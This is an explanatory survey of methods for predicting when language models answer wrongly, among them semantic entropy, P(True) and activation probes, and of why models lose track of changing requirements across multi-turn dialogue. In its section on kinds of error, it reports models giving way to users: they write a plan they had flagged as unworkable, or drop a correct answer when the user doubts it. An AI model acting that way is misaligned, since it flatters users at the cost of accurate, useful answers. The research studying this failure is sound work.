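# Predicting when language models fail in multi-turn dialogue

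## What failure predictors are and how they are tested on single prompts

A failure predictor is a score that estimates how likely a language model is to be wrong. False answers can be as fluent as true ones, so the wording of a reply is a poor guide to its reliability. The score instead draws on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the agreement among several of its answers, the model's own confidence estimate, or the values computed inside the network. A system with such a score can withhold a doubtful answer or check with the user before acting on it.

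Failure prediction is older than today's chatbots. Around 2000, researchers at AT&T used 4,692 calls to an automated telephone service to train and test a classifier that predicted, early in a call, whether the call would go wrong. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) reports an accuracy of about 79% after two exchanges, against 67.1% for assuming that every call goes well (2011 is the date of an online copy; the first results go back to 1999). The classifier did worst on calls that ended smoothly with the wrong task done. It labeled 68.5% of those calls as successes, though a version trained on equal numbers of successes and such failures missed 21.3%.

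Researchers have developed new failure predictors for chat models, but they have tested most of them on one question and one answer at a time (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*; Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*). In a conversation, a model can also go wrong because of something the user said several messages earlier.

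### What a chat model has to go on

A chat model receives the conversation as one long text rather than remembering earlier messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes how the software takes the list of messages, marks who wrote each one and joins them into a single sequence of tokens, which the model then continues. At the next turn (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the software supplies the whole history again with the new message at the end. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface to its Claude models "stateless" because each request must include the full history. Developers can also write the earlier replies in that history themselves instead of using Claude's.

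OpenAI describes its text requests in the same way. Both companies can also store a conversation so that the developer sends only the new message. The model's input stays the same, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input when a developer chains responses together. Caching can save some of the computation, but the reply still depends on the full sequence.

So the model keeps no separate record of what is currently true. Older dialogue systems kept one in a kind of form, called the belief state, which they updated before each database search. A language model can instead act directly from the transcript. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) starts from this contrast.

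Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north of a city. At turn 2 the user adds that it must have free parking, and at turn 3 asks about breakfast. At turn 4 the user changes the area to the centre, and the model searches a hotel database. It should search for a cheap hotel in the centre with free parking. Those requirements are the conversational state at that point. The word "north" is still in the history, so the model has to work out from the later message that it no longer applies.

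The model might search in the north after all, or search the centre but leave out the parking requirement. It might also fail for reasons mostly unrelated to the conversation, such as getting the database's query format wrong. These cases can be separated by putting everything the user wants into a single message, called a consolidated prompt, and running the search from that. A model that succeeds with the consolidated prompt but fails in the conversation has made a state error, while one that fails in both lacks some knowledge or ability. Model output is usually partly random, so a difference between two single runs could be due to chance, and a fair comparison needs repeated runs of each. State errors are common enough to matter, since models often do worse on a task when its details arrive over several turns.

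### Four ways to get a score

The cheapest scores use numbers that the model produces anyway. Before writing each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the text before it, their product is the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks with every token, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one whatever its quality. The usual remedy is a geometric mean:

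length-normalised likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Length normalisation is the same as averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities and taking the exponential. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty* that it assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which is true for some tasks but not others. It can also hide one uncertain token among many confident ones. Suppose the hotel search is twelve tokens long. Eleven are routine, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the twelfth is the area, "north", with a probability of 0.55. The product is 0.49, but the length-normalised likelihood is 0.94, which looks like high confidence even though the model was unsure of the area.

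Entropy looks at the spread of the alternatives at each position instead of the probability of the chosen token:

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the candidate tokens. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and greatest when all are equally likely. Bouchard and Chauhan work with the five likeliest candidates. They rescale those five probabilities to add up to one, divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from one, so that high values mean confidence, and then average over the answer.

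Both measures have a weakness that Kuhn and colleagues put at the centre of their paper. A model may hesitate between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", and its token probabilities then register uncertainty although nothing of substance is in doubt. Comparing whole answers gets round this. In its simplest form, self-consistency, one asks the model the same question m times, with some randomness, and takes the share of the samples that match the answer under test:

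confidence in a = (number of samples equal to a) / m

Zhang and colleagues suggest twenty samples as an example. Exact matching works for a city or a number. For sentences, one needs a way to decide that two answers mean the same, and semantic entropy supplies it in three steps. First, sample a set of answers. Second, sort them into clusters by meaning: a smaller language model judges, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question, and if both implications hold the two go into the same cluster. Third, add up the probabilities inside each cluster and compute the entropy over clusters:

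SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c. Kuhn and colleagues give a small example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three different strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. Once the first two merge, the entropy falls to 0.33. The method stands or falls with the clustering, and when the researchers checked 300 generated answers by hand, the smaller model's judgements of equivalence were right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

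*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version of semantic entropy that counts the answers in each cluster, for models whose makers do not release token probabilities. In one example, the method marked a correct answer as doubtful because the clustering separated samples that dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 from samples that gave only the year 1998.

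A more fundamental limit, acknowledged in the same paper, is that agreement misses errors a model makes consistently. It catches only arbitrary answers, which could change if the model were sampled again. In the hotel case, if six of ten sampled searches are for the centre and four are for the north, the semantic entropy is 0.67, which signals a possible error. If all ten are wrongly for the north, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct searches.

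A third family of predictors has the model rate its own answer. For verbal confidence, the prompt asks for a confidence score, say from 0 to 100, alongside the answer or after it. P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). After the model proposes an answer, a second prompt shows it the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". The researchers found that models tend to overestimate how plausible their own samples are, and that showing the model several of its other samples before the question improved the ratings considerably. Verbal confidence works through any chat window, while P(True) needs access to token probabilities. Each takes roughly one extra call.

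The last family looks inside. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier fitted to these lists. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, follow a typical recipe: run the model over each prompt without letting it write anything, save the activations h at the last token of the prompt, choose one layer, and fit a logistic regression,

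risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. Their probes predict whether a question is answerable at all, but the same recipe serves for whether the model will answer it correctly. In that case the researcher lets the model answer a few thousand questions, marks the answers and uses the marks as labels. To keep the test honest, they fit the probe on four fifths of the data, score the remaining fifth and rotate.

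Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler probe in *No Answer Needed*. They average the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, average those for questions it got wrong, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. The direction performed robustly with 160 examples, and it did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of more than 48,000. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires the model's weights, which for most commercial models only their makers have. It also requires questions labeled by whether the model answered them correctly, while the other families of predictors can work without labels.

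### This answer, the next one, or the whole conversation

Scores from the same family can predict different things. P(True) estimates the chance that an existing answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues paired it with P(IK), for "I know", which a model learns to estimate from the question alone, before it answers. It is the chance that the model's answer will be correct. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also predict whether the next answer will be correct. Other predictors estimate how a whole conversation or task will end, as the AT&T classifier did and as Bouchard and Chauhan do for models that use software tools over many steps.

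At turn 4 of the hotel conversation, a predictor that runs before the search can use only the turn-state, Kamiński and colleagues' term for the conversation up to and including the latest user message. It can prevent a bad search but has to anticipate it. A predictor that runs after the search can examine the query, including the word "north". A forecast at turn 2 of whether the user will end up with the right room depends on a change of mind that has not happened yet. Accuracy figures for these three tasks should not be ranked together.

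### Ranking and calibration

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of the two most common measures in the literature. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A perfect predictor gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the predictor tends to score successes as riskier than failures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

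Expected calibration error, or ECE, checks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that answers with a confidence of 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and the last term is the difference between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Others use bins of equal width, and the choice can change the result.

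A score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. In a hypothetical set of twenty hotel searches, fourteen are right and six are wrong. One score gives ten of them a confidence of 0.6, and six of those ten are right. It gives the other ten 0.8, and eight of those are right. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero. Pairing each wrong search with each right one makes 84 pairs. The wrong search has the lower confidence in 32 pairs, the same confidence in 40 and the higher confidence in 12. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (32 + 20) / 84, or 0.62, and the score is little help in picking out the wrong searches. A second score gives 0.99 to every right search and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error, but its ECE with ten bins of equal width is 0.28 because its average confidence is about 0.98 and only 70% of the searches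 are right.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking, because it can be corrected by rescaling the scores without changing their order. This leaves AUROC unchanged and requires only some labelled data. Calibration still matters when someone uses the score itself, to tell a customer how sure the system is or to weigh a risk against a cost.

AUROC and ECE also disagree in real results. In a benchmark of the small model Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.45 for semantic entropy on one question set. P(True) had a better ECE, 0.39, but its AUROC was 0.52, so choosing by calibration alone would have meant picking a score that was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same score's calibration can also vary between question sets. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang,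 Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the length-normalised likelihood of Llama-3.1-8B's first answers in a conversation and found an ECE of 0.06 on trivia questions and 0.24 on Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google Search queries.

### What single-prompt tests have shown

Researchers usually test a failure predictor by sending a model questions with known answers, each as a separate prompt with no history. They mark each reply right or wrong and measure how well the predictor's score separates the two groups. Farquhar and colleagues ran one of the broadest of these tests, using trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, search queries and arithmetic word problems on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy from ten samples averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True),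 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences, and 0.687 for a classifier on the hidden activations.

A score of 0.79 is a real but modest signal, since the predictor still rates a wrong answer as safer than a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. The models tested are also several generations old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the order of the methods may not be the same for current systems.

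It is also possible to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it, though not for every kind of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their direction on trivia and tested it on other kinds of question. It beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, and by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people. The alternatives included the model's stated confidence and classifiers that saw only the question's text, so the activations contain information about this particular model's chances of answering correctly that the text does not. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the direction stayed near chance no matter how much trivia data was used to fit it.

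Probes can predict failure on mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, and for one small mathematics model reached an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier that counted words. Their more worrying result concerns models that write out long reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now do. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76, so part of the signal was still present in a form the linear probe could not detect. Some of the signal may well have been lost, though, because the more a model works out after the prompt, the less its state at the end of the prompt can determine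 whether it will answer correctly.

A probe learns whatever distinguished right from wrong answers in its training questions, so it helps on new questions only if the same pattern holds. Farquhar and colleagues fitted their activation classifier on one question set and applied it to another, and its performance dropped. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), after training on trivia, still distinguished the mathematics and programming questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared probes across ten datasets and found that most pairs of datasets showed little or no meaningful generalisation beyond what token probabilities alone would have achieved, although the raw transfer results had looked encouraging.

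Token probabilities, agreement and self-report need no training on labelled errors, so they avoid that problem. But they can only detect an error that produces some sign, such as a low probability or answers that vary between samples. Errors on trivia often do, because a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different answer each time. In the hotel conversation, the model has all the facts it needs. Both "north" and "centre" are in its input, and if it picks the wrong one every time, its samples will agree. A probe trained on trivia may not help either, because none of its training prompts contained a requirement that a later message had replaced. When Kamiński and colleagues applied single-prompt probes to dialogue, the probes failed to detect when the user had said enough.

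## Errors that come from the course of a conversation

A language model that solves a problem from one complete prompt often fails when the user gives the same details over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured this by splitting existing test questions into pieces and comparing how models did on the whole and split versions. Other researchers have since run newer models on the same questions and edited the resulting conversations to learn why models do worse.

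### One question in several pieces

One of the questions, from the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, is how long Jay will take to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the sharded conversation, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that he is up against his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and how fast they melt. A model that answers once it has the rate and the target will get three hours, and must then abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

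A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next, reworded it to suit the conversation and revealed no more than one per message. On tasks with a right answer, the tested model could make several attempts, and the conversation ended once it got the answer right. The 600 questions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of about twenty documents. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each question ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

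They also tested a single prompt that listed all the pieces as bullets. Scores on this version averaged 95.1% of the scores on the original questions, so the rewording had little effect. In the sharded conversations, scores fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task.

The 39% is a relative loss, and it is the figure that the results table supports. On average, the models kept 61% of the score they got from the original question. A figure caption in the same paper gives the loss as 35%, and the introduction describes a drop from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of 28%. The caption doesn't show how the 35% was calculated. It may be a different average or a leftover from an earlier draft.

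Laban and Hayashi split 31 questions into two to eight pieces, and just two pieces was enough for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to get lost. But neither model did notably worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each pair of sentences can be translated more or less separately, whereas a late detail in a math problem, such as the fact that snowballs melt, can change the whole answer. The errors seem to come from having to revise an answer or combine information, and not simply from the number of turns.

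### Lost aptitude and lost reliability

An average can fall because a model has become unable to do some of the tasks, or because it now succeeds only some of the time. Laban and Hayashi separate the two by running each question ten times and comparing the best runs with the worst:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They illustrate the difference with a model that solves nine out of ten problems every time from a single prompt but averages 60% in conversation. If it now solves six of the problems every time and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen from 90% to 60% and its unreliability is still zero. If it instead solves all nine in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90%, but its unreliability has risen from zero to 90 points.

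The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs of the same question were about 50 points apart. But aptitude is a generous measure, because on a task scored as pass or fail, two successes in ten runs are enough for a full aptitude score. A model can therefore keep most of its aptitude and still fail most of the time.

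Some of the variation comes from the random choice of words, which developers can nearly eliminate by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. For GPT-4o, this cut unreliability on complete prompts from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability remained at around 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models can still give different replies to the same prompt at that setting, and a difference of one token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

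### How 2026 models fare

Newer models still do worse in conversations than on single prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the six sharded tasks. Scores were lower in conversation by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger drop for GPT-5.2, from about 91% to 48.5%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the second study used only the four tasks with right answers, where scores have more room to drop.

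Users in sharded conversations only add information, but real users also change their minds, make exceptions and ask for more than they can manage. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 490 scenarios of this kind, with a simulated user that reacts to the model's replies. A model passes a scenario if its final reply fits everything that applies at that point. Nine models each passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios, and Kimi-K3 scored highest.

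To find out how many failures came from the conversation itself, the researchers took 320 cases in which a model consistently failed and reran them as consolidated prompts. Half of them, 160, passed. The researchers did the same with 342 cases that had consistently passed, to check that the consolidated prompt did not itself cause failures.

| What the scenario tests | Mean pass rate in conversation | Failures that passed as one prompt | Passes that still passed as one prompt |
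|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of details that change | 92.0% | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Combining requirements given at different times | 57.4% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Letting a firm rule override a preference | 57.2% | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Noticing that a plan has outgrown the user's means | 24.6% | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Reopening an unsettled question before acting on it | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.6% |

The columns do not describe exactly the same cases, because the pass rates come from a revised set of scenarios, while the single-prompt test used the original set and four models. The result is clear in the first two rows, where most failures disappeared and nearly all passes survived. The failures that disappeared were therefore state errors.

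The last two rows are harder to interpret, because the consolidated prompt also caused failures in many cases that had gone well. In one scenario from the last row, a graduate asks whether a freelance business plan is workable, is told by the model that the finances don't work, and later asks for last-minute advice before visiting the first client. Kimi-K2.5 passed by referring back to the problems raised earlier in the conversation. A consolidated prompt contains the user's messages but not the model's objections, so it probably leaves out context that helped.

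### Three explanations

Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses to unreliability, which describes the pattern but doesn't explain why some runs fail and others succeed. They point to four behaviors: models propose complete answers too early, rely on their own earlier attempts, give too much weight to the first and last messages, and write long replies full of assumptions. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were on average 33% longer.

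Liu and colleagues argue that the models are able enough but misjudge what the user means. They split the chance of a given answer into two factors:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

with the sum running over everything the user might want. The first factor is the ability to carry out a clear request. The second is the ability to work out which request the user is making, and this is the one that suffers in conversation. When a message is vague, the model falls back on what an average user would want. If the user then supplies another detail without objecting to the last reply, the model may take the silence as approval.

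One remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and writes a complete request for the first model to answer. It follows a few rules drawn from examples of failed conversations, for example that a user who has not approved a solution is not satisfied with it. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. Across the three models tested, it recovered 57% to 62% of the lost performance. A memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, which is evidence against the idea that the failures are simply due to forgotten facts.

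The stronger part of their argument is less well supported. They claim that larger models could not recover the missing information because it is absent from the conversation. In a sharded conversation this is true in the early turns, but by the end the user has said everything, and models do nearly as well from a list of the same pieces as from the original question. The figures they reanalysed show models keeping about 60% of their performance and losing about 40%, but they report a relative loss of about 60% for all models, which would suggest a common cause. The mediator both clarifies the request and prevents the answering model from seeing its own earlier replies, so the improvement could come from either.

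Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score gap between single prompts and conversations was about 0.19, so replacing the replies closed roughly a seventh of it.

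That average is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Among the tasks scored as right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 for programming, where an earlier reply may contain useful code. Shorter histories do not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, the effect was nearly the same with one-word replacements (0.069) as with the word repeated to match the length of the original reply (0.068).

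The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did from a single prompt. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overstates the influence of single replies, since each conversation had about six chances to improve and some would have improved by luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

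Other experiments suggest that the conversation history contributes to errors. In one variant of the sharded test, the user restated every piece in a final message, giving GPT-4o all the information in one place, as in the consolidated prompt. It scored 76.6%, compared with 59.1% in the ordinary sharded conversation and 90.9% when no conversation preceded the list. Chen and colleagues swapped histories between models. A model that had failed a scenario passed it in 62.5% of cases when given the history of a model that had passed, and a model that had passed failed in 60.4% of cases when given the history of one that had failed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing the model's replies partly restored performance in multi-turn mathematics, and that in many real conversations models did about as well without the full history.

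These explanations mostly describe different stages of the same failure. A model guesses what the user wants before the user has finished explaining, the guess becomes part of the conversation history, and later replies build on it. The guess can differ from run to run, so the outcome can too. How much each stage contributes depends on the kind of error.

### Kinds of error

For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) reviewed real conversations from a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring problems: forgetting a constraint, breaking detailed instructions, failing to combine the latest decisions, picking the wrong object, acting before the conditions for action are met, and misreading a reference. They wrote 209 test conversations around these problems, each 12 to 76 turns long. The main score is a weighted percentage of the requirements that a reply meets. GPT-5.5 scored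 highest of 22 model configurations, with 77.2%, but only 41.1% of its replies met every requirement. Together with the other experiments, these cases suggest five main kinds of state error.

The snowball problem is an example of answering before enough is known. In the Hy-MultiTurn version, a user who manages medicine quality explains which formal events justify putting a batch in quarantine. The user later sends only weak evidence, such as a screenshot and an unsigned draft, and then asks for a table of quarantine actions. The model should record the facts and withhold the table. The best score on these tasks was 64.8%, lower than the best score on any of the other five problems, and extended reasoning helped less than it did on the others.

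In a different kind of error, the model loses a quiet constraint, which is information the user supplied without emphasis. For example, a user mentions in turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. In turn 45, after discussing other things, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which can kill cats. The best model scored 71.2% on such tasks. Some models leave out the lilies but recommend tulips, which are also toxic to cats, so a wrong answer does not always mean that the model lost the constraint.

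Models also make errors by using a value that has since changed. In one task, the monthly price of a subscription goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99, while the annual discount changes as well. With the final multiplier of 0.85, the annual price should be 99 × 12 × 0.85, or about 1,010. A model that still uses 129 will get about 1,316, even if its arithmetic is correct. Scores on these tasks ranged from 19.6% to 90.0%, the widest spread of the six. A late change can also require changes elsewhere in the answer. When a user adds sesame oil to a recipe but insists on ten ingredients, the model has to drop another one, remove it from the steps and recalculate the nutrition figures.

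The model's own replies affect these last two errors in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues removed the replies from the history and averaged the results over 17 models. The score rose from 61.3% to 75.1% on tasks with superseded values, probably because the models' own summaries had repeated old values. On tasks with quiet constraints, the score fell slightly, from 44.3% to 41.2%. Replacing the models' replies with GPT-5.5's raised the score on quiet constraints to 53.4%. A good reply can turn a passing remark about a cat into an explicit rule about safe plants, which is easier to apply forty turns later. This was a single run, so the small fall may be noise, but the difference between the two kinds of task is large. That difference may also explain why erasing replies had so little effect on average in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

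A model can also mistake what a word refers to. For example, a user sets a rule for refund tickets, spends a dozen turns on other matters, mentions a different type of ticket and then asks, "Does it still go that way?" The user means the refund tickets but mentioned the other type more recently. The best score on this kind of task was 78.0%. Models did better at picking out objects by a combination of stated properties, such as the plants that are not by the front desk, where the best score was 95.2%.

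In the last kind of error, the model gives way to the user. In one TurnFlow scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop. Over the conversation the plan grows to include daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and then the owner asks for a rollout schedule. The intended answer is that the bakery cannot do all this. Models often raise the problem at first and then write the schedule anyway. What counts as giving way is partly the test designers' judgement, and a user might reasonably want the schedule along with a warning. In a simpler case, a model drops a correct answer because the user doubts it.

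### How common these errors are

Ye and colleagues also checked how many real failures their six problems cover. They took a new sample of the chatbot's conversations with at least four user messages and had a language model label the most serious fault in each. Of 1,875 conversations, 1,354 had a substantial problem, and 643 of those (47.5%) fitted one of the six. The most common of the six was breaking instructions that had accumulated over the conversation, followed by misreading a reference. The remaining problems were mainly invented facts, failures of tools or text generation, gaps in specialist knowledge and poor handling of safety questions.

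Nearly half of the serious failures in this sample involved following the conversation. The sample came from a pool that the company had already filtered for likely problems, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. The researchers also did not rerun the conversations as consolidated prompts, and some of the 643 may not be state errors. A model that breaks one of thirty formatting rules in a long conversation might also break it when all thirty are in one prompt.

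### Why a predictor may miss them

A model with the wrong version of the task may show no sign of doubt, like a model that searches for hotels in the north every time. Dividing 60 snowballs by 20 an hour is easy, so the model can assign high probabilities to the tokens of "three hours" and may well rate the answer as correct when asked.

Methods based on agreement use variation to predict failure, but they may not capture the high unreliability of multi-turn conversations. The variation that Laban and Hayashi measured is between whole conversations, and a system in use has only one. By the last turn, the reply that sent the conversation wrong is already part of the input. When Chen and colleagues gave models their own recorded histories and regenerated only the final reply, no result changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Sampling that reply ten times would probably have shown agreement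 in the failed conversations as well as the successful ones. A predictor could then measure the model's confidence correctly and still miss the error, because the model is answering the wrong version of the task.

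## How models hold and misuse what was said earlier

A model that searches for hotels in the north after the user switched to the centre may have missed the change, or may have registered "centre" and failed to use it. The difference matters for failure prediction because a predictor can only compare the model's action with information that is still inside the model. Dokme and Heck looked for that information in eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used two collections of conversations, MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), in which users look for hotels, restaurants and other services.

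### What a probe can read before the model acts

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the model writes its database query, a position they call the decision site. A query is a list of slots and values: in "area: centre", "area" is the slot and "centre" is the value. One set of probes had to identify the slots on which the user had placed a requirement. Their F1 scores on MultiWOZ were between 0.752 and 0.808. (F1 combines the share of flagged slots that were correct with the share of correct slots that the probe flagged, and a perfect probe scores 1.)

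Just before the search at turn 4 of the hotel conversation, then, a probe could usually detect that the user wanted a particular area and had asked about parking, but it would be much worse at identifying which area. Dokme and Heck probed for 3,255 values that users had stated three turns before a query. Probes identified these values with an accuracy of 0.961 to 0.993 at the words where the user stated them, but only 0.182 to 0.313 at the decision site.

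The high figure is unsurprising, because the model computes its activations at the word "centre" largely from that word, and later text cannot change them. The low figure is more informative, because it suggests that these models mostly don't gather all the current values at the point where they act, although nothing prevents them from doing so. When the researchers added a slot's name to the prompt, as if the model had already written "area:", accuracy at that position rose to between 0.618 and 0.942. Even then, names, times and booking counts remained hard to read in Qwen-7B. The models seem to look up many values only when they are about to write them, so a predictor that runs before the query can recover a fair list of the requirements but few of their values.

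Updates also cause problems. In 304 SGD cases where the user changed a value, both values stayed readable where the user had stated them, with accuracies of 0.868 to 0.898 for the old value and 0.885 to 0.941 for the new one. But when a probe at the decision site had to choose which value was current, it scored 0.477 to 0.576, where guessing would give 0.5. On dialogues the researchers wrote for this test, the range was 0.510 to 0.591. Non-linear probes did no better on the four models where the researchers tried them.

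A probe's low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent. The specially written dialogues came in pairs that contained the same two values and differed only in the user's last instruction. Llama-70B chose the right value in both members of 72.1% of the pairs, compared with 2.7% for Qwen-7B. Even on items where the probe was wrong, Llama-70B chose correctly 82% of the time. Either the probe was applied in the wrong place or the model worked out the answer while writing it.

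Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found the current value by probing at a different moment. In their conversations, a preference such as the user's learning style changed several times before a direct question about the latest one. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, out of 21 candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 82.2%. This result fits with the earlier one, since the question names the preference much as "area:" names the slot.

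Comparing the value a probe reads with the value the model writes may predict errors. Guo and colleagues used their probe to explain errors but did not test how well it predicts them. A probe with a fixed list of 21 preferences would need new training data to handle hotel areas or subscription prices.

### Superseded values still influence the answer

A probe can detect a value that the model doesn't use in its answer. To test whether the models used the values the probes had found, Dokme and Heck stopped all later tokens from drawing on the words where the user had stated a value. This reduced the share of cases in which the models gave the correct value from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking equally long stretches of other text changed the result by less than one percentage point. In another experiment, they replaced the activations at those words with activations from a copy of the dialogue that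 named a different value. The models then wrote the substituted value in 58–67% of cases, up from around 10%.

The next experiment tested values that no longer applied. It used 214 pairs of dialogues in which a user states one value, such as a price range, and later proposes another. In one version the user then confirms the change, and in the other the user says to ignore it and keep the first value. The first value appears at the same place in both versions, but it is current in only one. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured it:

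z = log P(first value) − log P(second value)

They then masked the first value and measured how far z fell. Across the eight models, z fell by an average of 14.66 when the first value was current and by 6.31 when a later value had replaced it. Some fall is expected either way, because the mask removes the only mention of the first value. An update therefore weakens the influence of the old mention but doesn't end it.

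That influence can also persist after the update. Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, the difference was no longer statistically clear in four models, and the other four depended more on the old mention. Later messages often repeat the new value, and the experiment left those repetitions in place, so a model could depend less on the new mention without having gone back to the old value.

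Dokme and Heck also masked old values in conversations with a simulated user, where the errors arose on their own. Qwen-7B used an outdated value in 29 of 753 opportunities, and Llama-8B did so in 121 of 884. Masking the old mention corrected 17 (61%) of the 28 Qwen errors on which they could run every comparison, and 47 (39%) of the 121 Llama errors. Masking random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. The old mention therefore caused a good part of these errors, though many had some other cause.

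Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In their simplified model, which has a single layer, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value has an attention score of c and k old values have scores of o₁ to oₖ, then

P(current) = e^c / (e^c + e^o₁ + … + e^oₖ)

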